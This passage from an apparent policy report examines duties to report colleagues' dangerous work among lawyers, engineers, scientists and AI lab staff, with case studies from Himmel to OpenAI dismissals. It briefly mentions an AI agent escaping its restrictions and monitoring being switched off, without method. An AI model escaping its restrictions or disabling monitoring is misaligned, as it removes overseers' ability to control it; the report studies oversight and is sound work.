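The ABA's current version, Model Rule 8.3, is a template that binds lawyers only in states that adopt it. States have altered it, and their versions range from a weak suggestion to an absolute command, according to *Reputation and the Rules*. Washington's version, for example, says only that a lawyer "should" report.

ABA Journal's *Should It Be an Ethical Obligation to Report Other Lawyers* explains that the model rule applies to a lawyer who "knows" of another lawyer's violation, which means actual knowledge. In Illinois, according to Illinois Courts' *Attorney Discipline* (2019), a lawyer can have a duty to report without being certain, and a court can infer her knowledge from the circumstances, but suspicion alone is not enough. She has no duty to investigate, and if she is unsure she can usually wait to see how things develop. This protects lawyers who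 misjudge a colleague's conduct, but it also gives lawyers a reason to avoid finding out about violations.

Lawyers have to report a violation only if it raises "a substantial question" about the other lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise. In Illinois that means certain crimes, fraud and dishonesty. Lawyers there must report a colleague who they know has shoplifted a laptop, even if nobody prosecutes, but they do not have to report one who they know has neglected a case. Unlike doctors, lawyers therefore seldom have to decide whether a colleague is incompetent.

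The report must go to "the appropriate professional authority", usually the state's disciplinary agency. In Illinois this is the Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), and telling a trial judge does not count. If eight lawyers know about the stolen laptop, all eight must report it, even if they know that one of the others already has. Illinois's rule for lawyers is stricter on this point than Australia's rule for doctors.

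Model Rule 8.3 has two exceptions. Lawyers do not have to report what they learn in an approved assistance programme, which helps colleagues with problems such as addiction. They also do not have to report anything protected by Rule 1.6, which requires lawyers to keep secret nearly everything they learn while representing a client, unless the client consents.

The confidentiality exception is broad because lawyers often discover each other's misconduct while working on a client's case. *Calif. 'Snitch Rule' Drives Atty Ethics Reports ... And Confusion* (Karp, 2024) cites advice from the New York City bar's ethics committee that a lawyer who discovers a colleague's fraudulent billing cannot report it if doing so would breach client confidentiality. The client may be the person the colleague is cheating. Illinois has a narrower exception, which covers only attorney-client privilege and information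 that other laws protect. This difference was important in James Himmel's case.

### The Himmel case

Tammy Forsberg hired a lawyer named John Casey after a motorcycle accident. Casey settled her claim for $35,000 and kept the money, including about $23,000 that belonged to her. She then hired Himmel to get her share back. He found out what Casey had done and drafted an agreement under which Casey would pay her $75,000 and she would not start any civil, criminal or disciplinary proceedings against him. Himmel's fee, a third of whatever he recovered above her original share, would have been about $17,000.

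Casey broke the agreement, so Himmel sued him and won a $100,000 judgment. Himmel never told the ARDC about the theft, because Forsberg did not want him to. The ARDC found out anyway. The court disbarred Casey, and the ARDC then brought a case against Himmel for not reporting the theft.

The ARDC's hearing board recommended reprimanding him, and its review board recommended dismissing the case, according to *The Lawyer's Duty to Report Ethical Violations* (1989). The Illinois Supreme Court instead suspended him for a year. It held that his client's wishes were irrelevant, because his knowledge of the theft was not privileged.

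Himmel had served Forsberg well, and a disciplinary complaint might have made it harder to recover her money. But the private settlement did not protect Casey's other clients. ARDC's *1988 Annual Report* (1989) notes that he took money from several of them after Himmel's duty to report arose. One reason for reporting, according to the rule's commentary as published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, is that a violation that looks isolated may be part of a pattern that only an investigation can uncover.

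Himmel would probably have kept his licence under the ABA's wording. He learned of the theft while representing Forsberg, and she did not consent to a report, so Rule 1.6 would have excused his silence and might have required it. The best-known case of a lawyer punished for not reporting therefore depended on a state's exception being narrower than the one in the model rule.

### What Illinois lawyers did next

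In 1989, the first full year after the decision, the ARDC opened 922 investigations because of reports from lawyers, about 16% of its total, according to its *1989 Annual Report* (1990). In 1990 it opened 691, a quarter fewer, according to its *1990 Annual Report* (1991).

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to *Himmel*, because the ARDC's caseload figures for 1988 do not separate lawyers' reports from other complaints. Total investigations rose by 877 in 1989, after rising by only 59 the year before, which is consistent with a sudden wave of reports from lawyers. But Illinois was also still dealing with Operation Greylord, a federal investigation into corruption in the Chicago area's courts, which may have made lawyers more willing to report. The court also gave people who complained to the ARDC immunity from lawsuits, but only in October 1989, too late to explain much of that year's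 increase. In 1990 the total rose by another 647 even though lawyers' reports fell, so clients and others must have been complaining more.

Lawyers continued to report each other, but in smaller numbers. Their reports made up 9.4% of the complaints the ARDC received in 2015 and 10% (about 500 reports) in 2018, according to the ARDC's *2018 Annual Report Highlights*. The profession had grown by more than 70% since 1989, and the rate had dropped from about 17 reports per 1,000 registered lawyers to about 5, though complaints from other people had also become rarer.

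Lawyers' reports were unusually likely to lead to formal charges. They led to a third of the formal complaints that the ARDC approved in 2013 and 26% in 2014, according to its *2014 Annual Report Highlights*. If lawyers made about 10% of all complaints in those years too, their reports were roughly three times as likely as the average complaint to end in charges. Some of that difference arises because the rule requires lawyers to report only serious misconduct, while clients often complain about neglect or unanswered messages. But only about 3% of all complaints led to charges, so perhaps nine in ten lawyers' reports did not.

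The ARDC has seldom charged anyone else with Himmel's offence. Of the 93 formal complaints filed in 1993, one alleged a failure to report another lawyer, according to the ARDC's *1993 Annual Report* (1994). In 2018 the ARDC received 12 such allegations, but none of that year's 59 formal complaints or 79 cases that ended in a sanction included one, according to its *2018 Annual Report*. In 2025 it received 23 such allegations and again included none in its 48 formal complaints. Charges seem to be rare in other states too. Jonathan Arons, an ethics lawyer in San Francisco, told Karp that his colleagues around the country could not think of a single prosecution.

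Illinois lawyers nevertheless worry about the duty. They use Himmel's name as a verb, as in "I had to Himmel that guy", according to the Illinois Courts article. In 2018 the ARDC's ethics helpline took 288 calls from lawyers asking when they had to report someone, and in 2025 this was still the most common subject of calls. One suspension seems to have made a whole profession aware of a rule that regulators hardly ever enforce. The calls suggest that many lawyers still find the rule unclear after three decades.

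### California and the Girardi scandal

California lawyers had resisted a duty to report since the 1980s, when other states were adopting one. They called it a "snitch rule" and feared that opponents in a lawsuit would use it against each other, according to Above the Law's *A New Year's Resolution Gone Bad and a Final Jeopardy Answer* (2022). The state considered and rejected such a rule twice.

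California reversed its position and adopted a reporting duty because of Thomas Girardi, a celebrated Los Angeles trial lawyer who stole millions of dollars from his clients' settlements. Some of his colleagues allegedly knew and said nothing. The California Supreme Court approved the state's own Rule 8.3 in June 2023, and it took effect that August.

Lawyers' silence was only part of the problem, because the State Bar of California had received about 200 complaints against Girardi over four decades and had not stopped him. The Illinois figures suggest that a colleague's report might have carried more weight than an angry client's, but the bar might have failed to act on that too.

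California's rule requires lawyers to report when they know of "credible evidence" that another lawyer has committed a crime or acted dishonestly in a way that casts substantial doubt on that lawyer's fitness to practice. This is a lower standard than knowing the misconduct happened. The rule is otherwise narrow. Lawyers don't have to report conduct that is legal in California but a crime elsewhere, such as cannabis use, and their other obligations sometimes override the duty, according to the Orange County Bar Association's *No One Likes a Snitch Other Than the State Bar* (2024).

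Karp reports that the State Bar received 604 complaints from lawyers between August 2023 and March 2024, 82% more than in the same months a year earlier. Lawyers filed 63% of them, about 380, under the new rule. But the total rose by only about 270, so lawyers may have made around a hundred of those 380 reports even without the rule. George Cardona, the bar's chief trial counsel, said his "best guess" was that the rule explained at least some of the rise.

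An increase in reports is useful only if the reports are good, and the early signs were mixed. Ed McIntyre, an ethics lawyer in San Diego, thought lawyers were reporting because they feared discipline for staying silent. Another ethics lawyer, David Carr, expected few of the complaints to lead to any action, because the bar closes the vast majority of complaints it receives. By June 2024, nobody had accused a lawyer of breaking the new rule by failing to report.

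Edward Lear, who defends lawyers in disciplinary cases, said that most lawyers who called him about the rule did not want to report and hoped he could find them a clever excuse. Carr had advised junior lawyers who wondered whether they had to report their own boss. A junior researcher at an AI company could easily be in the same position, because the person running a dangerous experiment may also decide whether she is promoted.

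### Reports as threats

Lawyers have an unusual opportunity to misuse a duty to report because they often oppose each other in disputes. A lawyer who is losing a case could threaten to report the opposing lawyer unless that lawyer's client settles. California forbids such threats in civil disputes, and lawyers who make them risk discipline, according to the State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Making a report that one knows to be false and malicious is also a misdemeanour there, but honest reports are protected from lawsuits.

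Illinois has a similar ban, which covers threats of criminal prosecution as well as threats of discipline. The ARDC received 50 allegations of such threats in 2018 and 27 in 2025. In both years these outnumbered the allegations of failing to report, but none of them appeared in that year's formal complaints. The figures don't show how many of the alleged threats were actually made, or how many lawyers gave in to a threat and never complained.

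A duty to report makes such threats harder to defend. A lawyer who offers to keep quiet in return for a settlement admits that she knows of something serious and is willing to break her own duty. The same is true of a promise of silence like the one in Himmel's agreement. In 1993 three of the ARDC's 93 formal complaints accused lawyers of making a deal with a client not to pursue a disciplinary complaint. Such deals are especially harmful because they hide the misconduct from the lawyer's future clients.

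AI researchers compete for computing power, credit and promotion. A researcher could hint that she will report a rival's experiment unless he gives up some of his computing time. A company that imposed a duty to report would need to ban such threats as clearly as California bans them for lawyers.

### Reporting up the ladder

Corporate lawyers have another duty to report, which keeps the information inside the company. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 307 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to set standards for lawyers who represent companies before it, and the SEC's rule took effect in 2003.

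Under that rule, a lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation, such as securities fraud, must tell the company's chief legal officer, or both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must then investigate. If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she must go to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. A junior lawyer can meet the duty by telling her supervisor, who must then take the matter further.

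This procedure largely avoids the problem of client confidentiality, because the lawyer's client is the company itself and telling its directors reveals nothing to outsiders. The rule also allows her, but does not require her, to tell the SEC in some circumstances, such as to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury. The SEC considered requiring outside lawyers to resign and notify it if the company failed to respond, but never did.

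The evidence that the rule changed lawyers' conduct is weak. Reports to a chief legal officer are usually confidential, so nobody can count them as the ARDC counts reports in Illinois. The SEC has rarely, if ever, disciplined a lawyer only for failing to report up the ladder. The rule is also hard to enforce because it requires a report only when the evidence is so strong that a prudent lawyer would be unreasonable not to conclude that a violation was reasonably likely. A lawyer who said nothing can usually argue that her doubts were reasonable.

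Some lawyers do report to the board. In 2013 Sanford Wadler, the general counsel of the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, told the board's audit committee that he suspected bribery in China. The company dismissed him a few months later. In 2017 a jury awarded him about $11 million, though an appeals court later set aside part of the verdict. Wadler might have reported his suspicions even without the rule.

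### What this means for AI labs

The Illinois experience suggests that an authority may not have to punish many people to make others take a duty seriously, but it does have to choose the case well. Himmel knew about a theft, wrote his client's silence into a contract and stood to earn a fee from that contract. A comparable AI case would involve a researcher who knew that a teammate had switched off required monitoring and helped to hide it. By contrast, punishing the on-call staff who misjudged the June alert at OpenAI would mainly discourage people from looking at alerts.

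The case would also have to be public. The Illinois Supreme Court published its reasons, so every lawyer in the state could read them. AI companies normally dismiss someone for staying silent in private, and colleagues hear only rumours about why. A company could circulate an anonymised account of the case, but researchers elsewhere would learn little unless a regulator published one too.

Confidentiality is the bigger problem for a duty to report at AI labs. Nearly everything a researcher knows about a colleague's experiment is confidential, often under the kind of agreement that has caused disputes at OpenAI. A duty that exempted confidential information, as Model Rule 8.3 does, would exempt almost everything worth reporting to a regulator. It would also be harder to justify than the lawyers' exemption. Clients need to confide in their lawyers to get proper advice, whereas a company's confidentiality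 agreement may protect the organisation that is creating the danger.

Some reports would contain information that should stay secret. Details of how an agent escaped its restrictions could help somebody repeat the escape, and a description of a new training method could help a competitor. Sending such reports to a recipient that can keep them secret would address both risks without excusing anyone from reporting. An up-the-ladder rule, which sends reports to superiors within the organization, would do this, but it would add little where the directors had already approved the experiment.

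## What have engineers and scientists done about colleagues' dangerous work?

A duty to report helps only when someone who knows of a danger would otherwise keep quiet. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers told their superiors that the launch was unsafe, and their superiors went ahead anyway, so a duty to report could have done little. It might have helped before the first gene-edited babies were born, when dozens of people knew or suspected what was coming and apparently none of them asked an authority to stop it.

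### Engineers' codes and the industrial exemption

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) includes two reporting duties in its code of ethics. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". An engineer who knows of an alleged violation of the code must report it to the appropriate professional bodies and, when relevant, to public authorities.

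Doctors' and lawyers' duties mostly concern individuals who misbehave. The engineers' code also covers work that an employer has decided to continue despite an objection. But it does not name the authority the engineer should notify, and for many products she would struggle to find one.

The engineers' code handles confidentiality better than the lawyers' Model Rule 8.3. Engineers normally need consent to reveal an employer's information, but they may reveal whatever the law or the code requires. An engineer therefore has a weaker excuse than a lawyer for keeping a danger confidential. Engineers may also complain anonymously. NSPE's ethics board accepted in *Duty To Report Violation* that an anonymous complaint does far more good than none, though it preferred engineers to come forward openly.

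The NSPE has no power over engineers who are not members, but state licensing boards have the legal power to take away the licence of an engineer who breaks their rules. Those rules commonly require licensed engineers to speak up when someone overrules them on a matter of public safety.

Most American engineers, however, have no licence to lose. Design World explains that state laws contain an "industrial exemption", which generally frees engineers from licensing if they work for a private firm that sells its products in other states. NSPE finds exemptions in 53 US states and territories, though the details vary. Most states do not require a licensed engineer to be in charge of designing an aeroplane.

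Engineers disagree about whether to keep the licensing exemption. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls on states to abolish it and to license every engineer "in responsible charge" of work that could affect public safety. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2014) argued that ending the exemption would demand more of engineers and companies without further benefiting the public. It offered to reconsider if most state boards made it easy to use one state's licence in another. Elden, in *Should Exempted Engineers in Industry Be Expected to Protect the Public*, wants industrial engineers to be licensed partly so that state boards can support those who face dismissal for protecting the public.

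Like exempt engineers, AI researchers build products that can endanger strangers, and no licensing board can discipline them for keeping quiet. If a legislature decided to license them, the NSPE's approach would be a sensible model, because it would cover the person who approves a risky test without requiring a licence from everyone who works on it. But it would leave out many of the junior staff who are likely to notice a problem first.

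### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. As early as 1985, Roger Boisjoly, a company engineer, warned that the joints could fail in cold weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012). He wrote that the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order", Space.com reports in *Roger Boisjoly, Engineer Who Warned of Challenger Shuttle Disaster, Dies at 73*.

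On the evening of January 27, 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues tried to persuade NASA to postpone the next morning's launch, because temperatures could fall to 18°F (-8°C) overnight. They had data, documents and photographs, and Thiokol's executives agreed at first. The company officially recommended against launching, according to Michigan Public (2026). A NASA official asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then, in the words of one of NPR's sources, "put their management hats on", overruled the engineers and told NASA to go ahead.

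Michigan Public (2021) reports that Allan McDonald, who led the Thiokol engineers, refused to sign the launch authorisation for the space shuttle Challenger. On the drive to work the next morning, another engineer, Bob Ebeling, beat his hands on the dashboard and said that everyone was going to die. The shuttle broke apart just over a minute after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

The engineers had told their managers and their customer about the danger, so a duty to report would have required little more of them. Under the NSPE's code, they would have had to notify another authority, but NASA approved its own launches, and they had one night to find somebody who could overrule it.

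The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. The NASA managers who had argued with Thiokol had not told those officials. A rule requiring anyone who received a safety objection to pass it on to the person making the decision might have achieved more than a duty on the engineers to report.

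Boisjoly was right about the danger but wrong about the timing. He had expected the seals to fail on the launch pad, and he told NPR that he and his colleagues were relieved when the shuttle lifted off safely. If a duty to report applied only to people who could predict an accident precisely, even Boisjoly would have been exempt.

Twelve days after the explosion, McDonald heard a NASA official gloss over the engineers' objections at a closed hearing of the commission, and he stood up and corrected the official. Boisjoly also testified, and afterwards his neighbours and workmates shunned him. "It absolutely destroyed me," he said later. In *Challenger's Whistle-Blower*, Pennisi describes him starting several new careers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Boisjoly its Prize for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility, and he spent his later years lecturing on ethics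 at work.

### Warnings and silence at Boeing

Boeing 737 MAX crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, describes Boeing employees who gave warnings and others who kept quiet.

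In June 2016, Boeing engineers asked how a faulty sensor reading would affect MCAS and whether pilots could cope if the system kept activating. Their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did not address them adequately. The engineers had identified some of the main problems behind the first crash more than two years before it happened.

In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the aircraft, warned his superiors that exhausted staff were working too fast, and recommended pausing production. Boeing did not slow down, and he retired that August. After the first crash, he wrote to the chief executive, the company's lawyers and every member of the board. No director replied, and the second aircraft crashed less than three weeks after his letter to the board. He and his lawyers then sent seven letters to federal officials, including three to the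 head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety. The FAA interviewed him only after members of Congress had publicly pressured the agency's leader.

The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described had caused either crash. Boeing's chief executive testified that the company had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns, but admitted it had not changed the production rate. Pierson had already gone to almost everyone, inside and outside the company, to whom a duty could have required him to report, so such a duty would have changed nothing.

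Boeing also failed to disclose a fault in a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 the company discovered that the alert worked on fewer than 20% of its 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing reviewed the problem internally, concluded that it did not make the aircraft unsafe, and put off the repair until 2020. One employee thought pilots needed a bulletin about what they might be missing, and a colleague suggested a different kind of notice, but Boeing sent neither. By the time of the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault and had not told the FAA or the airlines.

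Boeing and the FAA maintain that the alert was not critical to safety, although Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence left the pilots of the first aircraft less aware of what was happening. A duty to report any breach of the rules, like Australia's duty to report intoxicated doctors, would have avoided this argument. The FAA had approved a design with a working alert, so every aircraft without one broke the rules, however dangerous the fault was. An AI company could similarly require staff to report any test that departs from its published safety framework.

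The engineers who carried out the required safety assessments are harder to classify. They failed to flag the aircraft's fatal flaws, according to The Spokesman-Review. A duty to report might have helped if they noticed the flaws and kept quiet, but it would have made no difference if they never noticed them.

### Pressure on the engineers who act for the regulator

The FAA relies on some Boeing employees to check the company's work for the agency. These employees have an official role in protecting the public, but Boeing pays them. In November 2016, at the height of 737 MAX certification, Boeing surveyed them and received more than 520 replies. Of the respondents, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and four fifths of that group said they had experienced it more than once. They complained of heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their two roles.

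A Wall Street Journal article quoted on a pilots' forum reported that 29% of those surveyed worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. More than 80% were still confident that Boeing had procedures for dealing with it, and the company's chief executive told Congress that 97% understood how to report it. Staff can evidently know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do so. Aviation also has a confidential reporting system outside the companies, which is one way to reduce that fear.

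The FAA interviewed some of these employees between May and July 2021, and 35% raised concerns about conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviación al Día (2021). One described design engineers who "don't listen and keep pushing", as quoted in The Daily Herald's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. The FAA told Boeing that its culture appeared to stop these employees from communicating openly with the agency. It was unclear how many people the FAA had interviewed or how representative they were.

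In a 2022 survey that Boeing commissioned from an outside firm, 24.1% of respondents expressed some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, a lower share than in an internal survey in 2019, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. The drop from 29% in 2016 to 24% in 2022 is weak evidence of progress because the two figures come from different questions.

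Congress had ordered an independent study after the crashes, and the experts reported in February 2024, weeks after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight (Fortune, 2024). They found that Boeing had reorganised these employees' management, which made retaliation harder but still possible, for example through decisions about pay. If Boeing had imposed a duty to report without fixing this, employees would have had to choose between breaking the rule and risking their pay.

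### How often scientists report misconduct

In 2008, Sandra Titus, James Wells and Lawrence Rhoades published in Nature a large survey of research misconduct, meaning inventing data, falsifying it or plagiarising. Much of this endangers nobody, but the survey shows how often researchers report one another.

The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research, sponsored the survey. It went to one researcher per department, which reduced the risk of counting the same incident twice, and about half replied (Fanelli 2009, *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*). The 2,212 respondents worked at 605 institutions, and nearly 9% of them had seen possible misconduct in the previous three years (Fisher 2008, *Survey*). Titus and her colleagues discarded incidents that did not fit the federal definition, which left 201 cases.

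University officials learned of 58% of the cases. The researchers surveyed had reported 24% themselves, and someone else had reported another 33%. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported the remaining 42%. By comparison, two thirds of the doctors surveyed in 2009 had personally reported their most recent dangerous colleague. Their higher rate does not show that the doctors' duty to report works, because a surgeon who operates drunk is a more urgent problem than a scientist who copies a paragraph.

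Smaller surveys also found low reporting rates. In one survey included in Fanelli's review, biostatisticians had reported 22% of the 49 cases they knew about, and in another, health education professors had told a supervisor about 36% of 33 cases. These samples are too small for a precise estimate.

Titus and her colleagues estimated that researchers with funding from the National Institutes of Health see about 2,325 possible cases a year and report 1,350 of them. Gill (2008) reports in *US research fraud poll sparks alarm* that they called this reporting rate "alarming". Yet the Office of Research Integrity saw an average of only 24 cases a year. Some of the reported incidents were probably innocent, and universities may have dealt with others properly. But universities investigate their own staff and have reason to avoid the expense and embarrassment. In earlier studies Gill cites, institutions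 pressured up to four in ten whistleblowers to drop their allegations.

Misconduct can also continue after someone reports it. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) describes an analysis of known research misconduct cases. In 28% of them, an earlier report had failed to stop the wrongdoing. A duty to report might bring in some of the thousand or so cases that nobody reports each year, but it would also send more reports to universities that sometimes ignore the ones they already get.

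### The people He Jiankui told

In March 2017 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples for an experiment on human embryos. He Jiankui planned to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make the children resistant to HIV. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place, and the children could pass any damage on to their descendants. Weeks before he began recruiting, he had told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving such problems would be "extremely irresponsible".

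In November 2018, the world learned that He Jiankui's experiment had led to the birth of gene-edited twin girls. His publicist counted about sixty people outside the study who had already known about the experiment or suspected it, including several prominent American scientists, according to Cohen (2019) in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*.

| Scientist | What he knew | How he responded |
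|---|---|---|
| Michael Deem, Rice University, He's doctoral adviser | Attended a meeting in June 2017 where couples discussed taking part | Later told the Associated Press that participants understood the risks |
| William Hurlbut, Stanford | Knew that He wanted to do the experiment, but not that it had begun | Tried to dissuade him |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | Heard in January 2018 that an ethics panel had approved the study | Criticised the plan for at least half an hour and assumed he had dissuaded him |
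| Stephen Quake, Stanford, He's former supervisor | Knew of the plan early on and of a pregnancy in April 2018 | Advised against it, then urged him to get ethical approval, and later congratulated him on the pregnancy |
| Craig Mello, University of Massachusetts, Nobel laureate | Learned of the pregnancy by email | Objected that it put the child's health at risk, and asked not to hear more |

Choi and Marchione (2019) report in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* that Mello also remained an adviser to He's biotech company. Several of these scientists tried informally to dissuade He, but they failed, and there is no sign that any of them told an authority.

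Porteus had the best opportunity to prevent the births. When he heard about the plan in January 2018, an attempt to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo had already failed, and the twins' mother was probably not yet pregnant. But he thought he was discussing a proposal, so a duty that applied only to people who knew dangerous work was under way would not have covered him. By April, Quake and Mello knew about a pregnancy. It was too late to prevent that one, but a report might have prevented the second, which He Jiankui revealed in November.

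They could have told He's university, which later said it had been unaware of the experiment. They could also have contacted the hospital named on the ethics approval, which might have told them what it said later, that its ethics committee had never met to discuss the study and that the signatures were probably forged. They could have told Chinese health officials, although He's messages suggest that he had discussed the announcement with a local deputy mayor. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, believes the Chinese government knew all along, in which case reporting the experiment to it might have achieved nothing.

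Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that the scientists defended their silence by saying they had been unsure of He Jiankui's intentions, had felt bound by confidentiality and had known of no global body to tell. Uncertainty was a reasonable excuse for Porteus, but not for anyone who knew about the pregnancy. Confidentiality is also a poor excuse when a child may be harmed. The lack of a body to tell was a real problem, and Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, propose creating one.

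The universities' inquiries did little to clarify what the scientists should have done. Stanford cleared Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus without publishing details of its review, even though the president of He Jiankui's university had accused Quake of helping to direct the experiment. Rice opened an investigation into Deem, who later left the university. Williams writes in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* that Deem, through his lawyers, denies a report that he regularly received data from the trial. *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (MIT Technology Review, December 2019) described the American universities' accounts of their involvement as incomplete or equivocal. That month a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

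An American university can require its staff to report what they learn about dangerous work abroad, even though it cannot discipline a scientist in Shenzhen. Under such a rule Mello could have forwarded He's email to his university's research office, which could then have contacted the university in Shenzhen. AI researchers who hear about a reckless experiment at a foreign lab could likewise report it to their own employer, provided someone there was willing to contact the lab.

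## What happens to people who report, at AI labs and elsewhere?

People who report a danger at work sometimes lose their jobs, but nobody knows how often this happens at AI companies. The public record consists of a few disputes, nearly all at OpenAI, in which the company and the former employee disagree about why the employee had to leave. Researchers have surveyed other industries more thoroughly, but the figures are easy to misread.

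### Why retaliation rates vary so much

If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees notice something dangerous, 100 report it, and 30 believe a manager punished them for reporting, the retaliation rate is 3% of all staff, 15% of those who noticed the danger, or 30% of those who reported it. A researcher deciding whether to report needs the last figure. Ideally it would cover only people who reported to the same kind of recipient, because telling a manager may carry very different risks from telling a regulator.

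Many surveys ask about fear of retaliation rather than retaliation itself. The Boeing employees who expressed concern about retaliation and the doctors who gave fear of retribution as a reason for staying silent had not necessarily suffered any. Their answers help explain why people stay silent, but such fear could be just as common at an employer that never punished anyone. The studies of universities that pressured whistleblowers to drop their allegations come closer to measuring what happened to people. But such pressure is much milder than dismissal, and a survey that counted only dismissals would have missed it.

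Motive is the hardest part of retaliation to establish, because an employer that punished someone for reporting has a strong reason to deny it. The employee can also be wrong about the motive, for example by blaming the report for a poor review she would have received anyway. Surveys usually count the retaliation employees believe they experienced, so they will tend to produce higher rates than court records, which count what employees can prove.

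Well-known cases are an even worse guide to what usually happens to people who report. If a manager thanks a researcher for her warning and stops the experiment, newspapers don't hear about it, so public cases are probably worse than average. But people who left quietly or signed agreements not to talk are also missing from the public record.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing his vested equity, the shares he had already earned. According to Gantt, a Harvard law student who has written about whistleblowers at AI companies, OpenAI initially made this equity, worth about $1.7 million, conditional on his signing an agreement not to disparage the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign and criticised OpenAI anyway. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign.

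Both accounts can be true. If a company threatens to take someone's shares but never does, a survey of retaliation would record nothing. But Kokotajlo had to decide before he knew whether the company would carry out its threat, and a colleague with a mortgage and no savings might well have signed.

The threat attached a penalty to future criticism. Employees faced it whether or not they had reported anything, so strictly speaking it was not retaliation. Gantt points out that California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to block the disclosures the law protects.

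Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. This is one critic's impression of a company he had left, but many scientists would consider being unable to publish a serious penalty.

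### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the 2024 open letter

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and that it was unclear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), he disputed the allegation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

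The two sides seem to agree that a document left the company but disagree about whether it was sensitive. Outsiders cannot judge that without reading it. Researchers often ask people elsewhere to comment on their ideas, so a company that tolerates this for months and then dismisses someone for it will surprise its staff. But the person who wrote a document is a poor judge of whether a competitor could learn from it.

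Two months later Kokotajlo signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter against confidentiality agreements at AI companies. The signatories had a good legal reason to worry because, as Gantt explains, the whistleblower laws then in force generally covered only people who reported violations of the law, and much of what the signatories feared was legal.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* places the letter in a pattern Platformer had already seen at Meta and Google. Executives support a safety team for a while, then lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and some of its members speak out. The company responds by dissolving the team and announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

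OpenAI did something similar in early 2026, when it disbanded a "mission alignment" team it had created in 2024, according to a Platformer report cited by CNN. Companies can reorganise for ordinary business reasons, and CNN reported nothing linking this case to a complaint. But a company that wanted to silence a critic could eliminate her job this way without accusing her of anything, and she would find the motive very hard to prove.

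### Ryan Beiermeister

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI's stated reason was discrimination against a male employee. According to CNN, she told the Journal that this was "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised at the company.

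The order of events suggests retaliation, but only weakly. Safety executives are paid to object to risky products, so almost any who is fired, for whatever reason, will have recently objected to something. A company that is retaliating can also use this fact in its defense, by saying that the executive had raised concerns for years without trouble. Deciding between the two accounts would require knowing who made the discrimination complaint, when, and on what evidence, none of which is public.

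Beiermeister was also disagreeing with a product decision rather than reporting a colleague, so a duty to report would probably not have applied to her.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

The best-documented dispute began on October 1, 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

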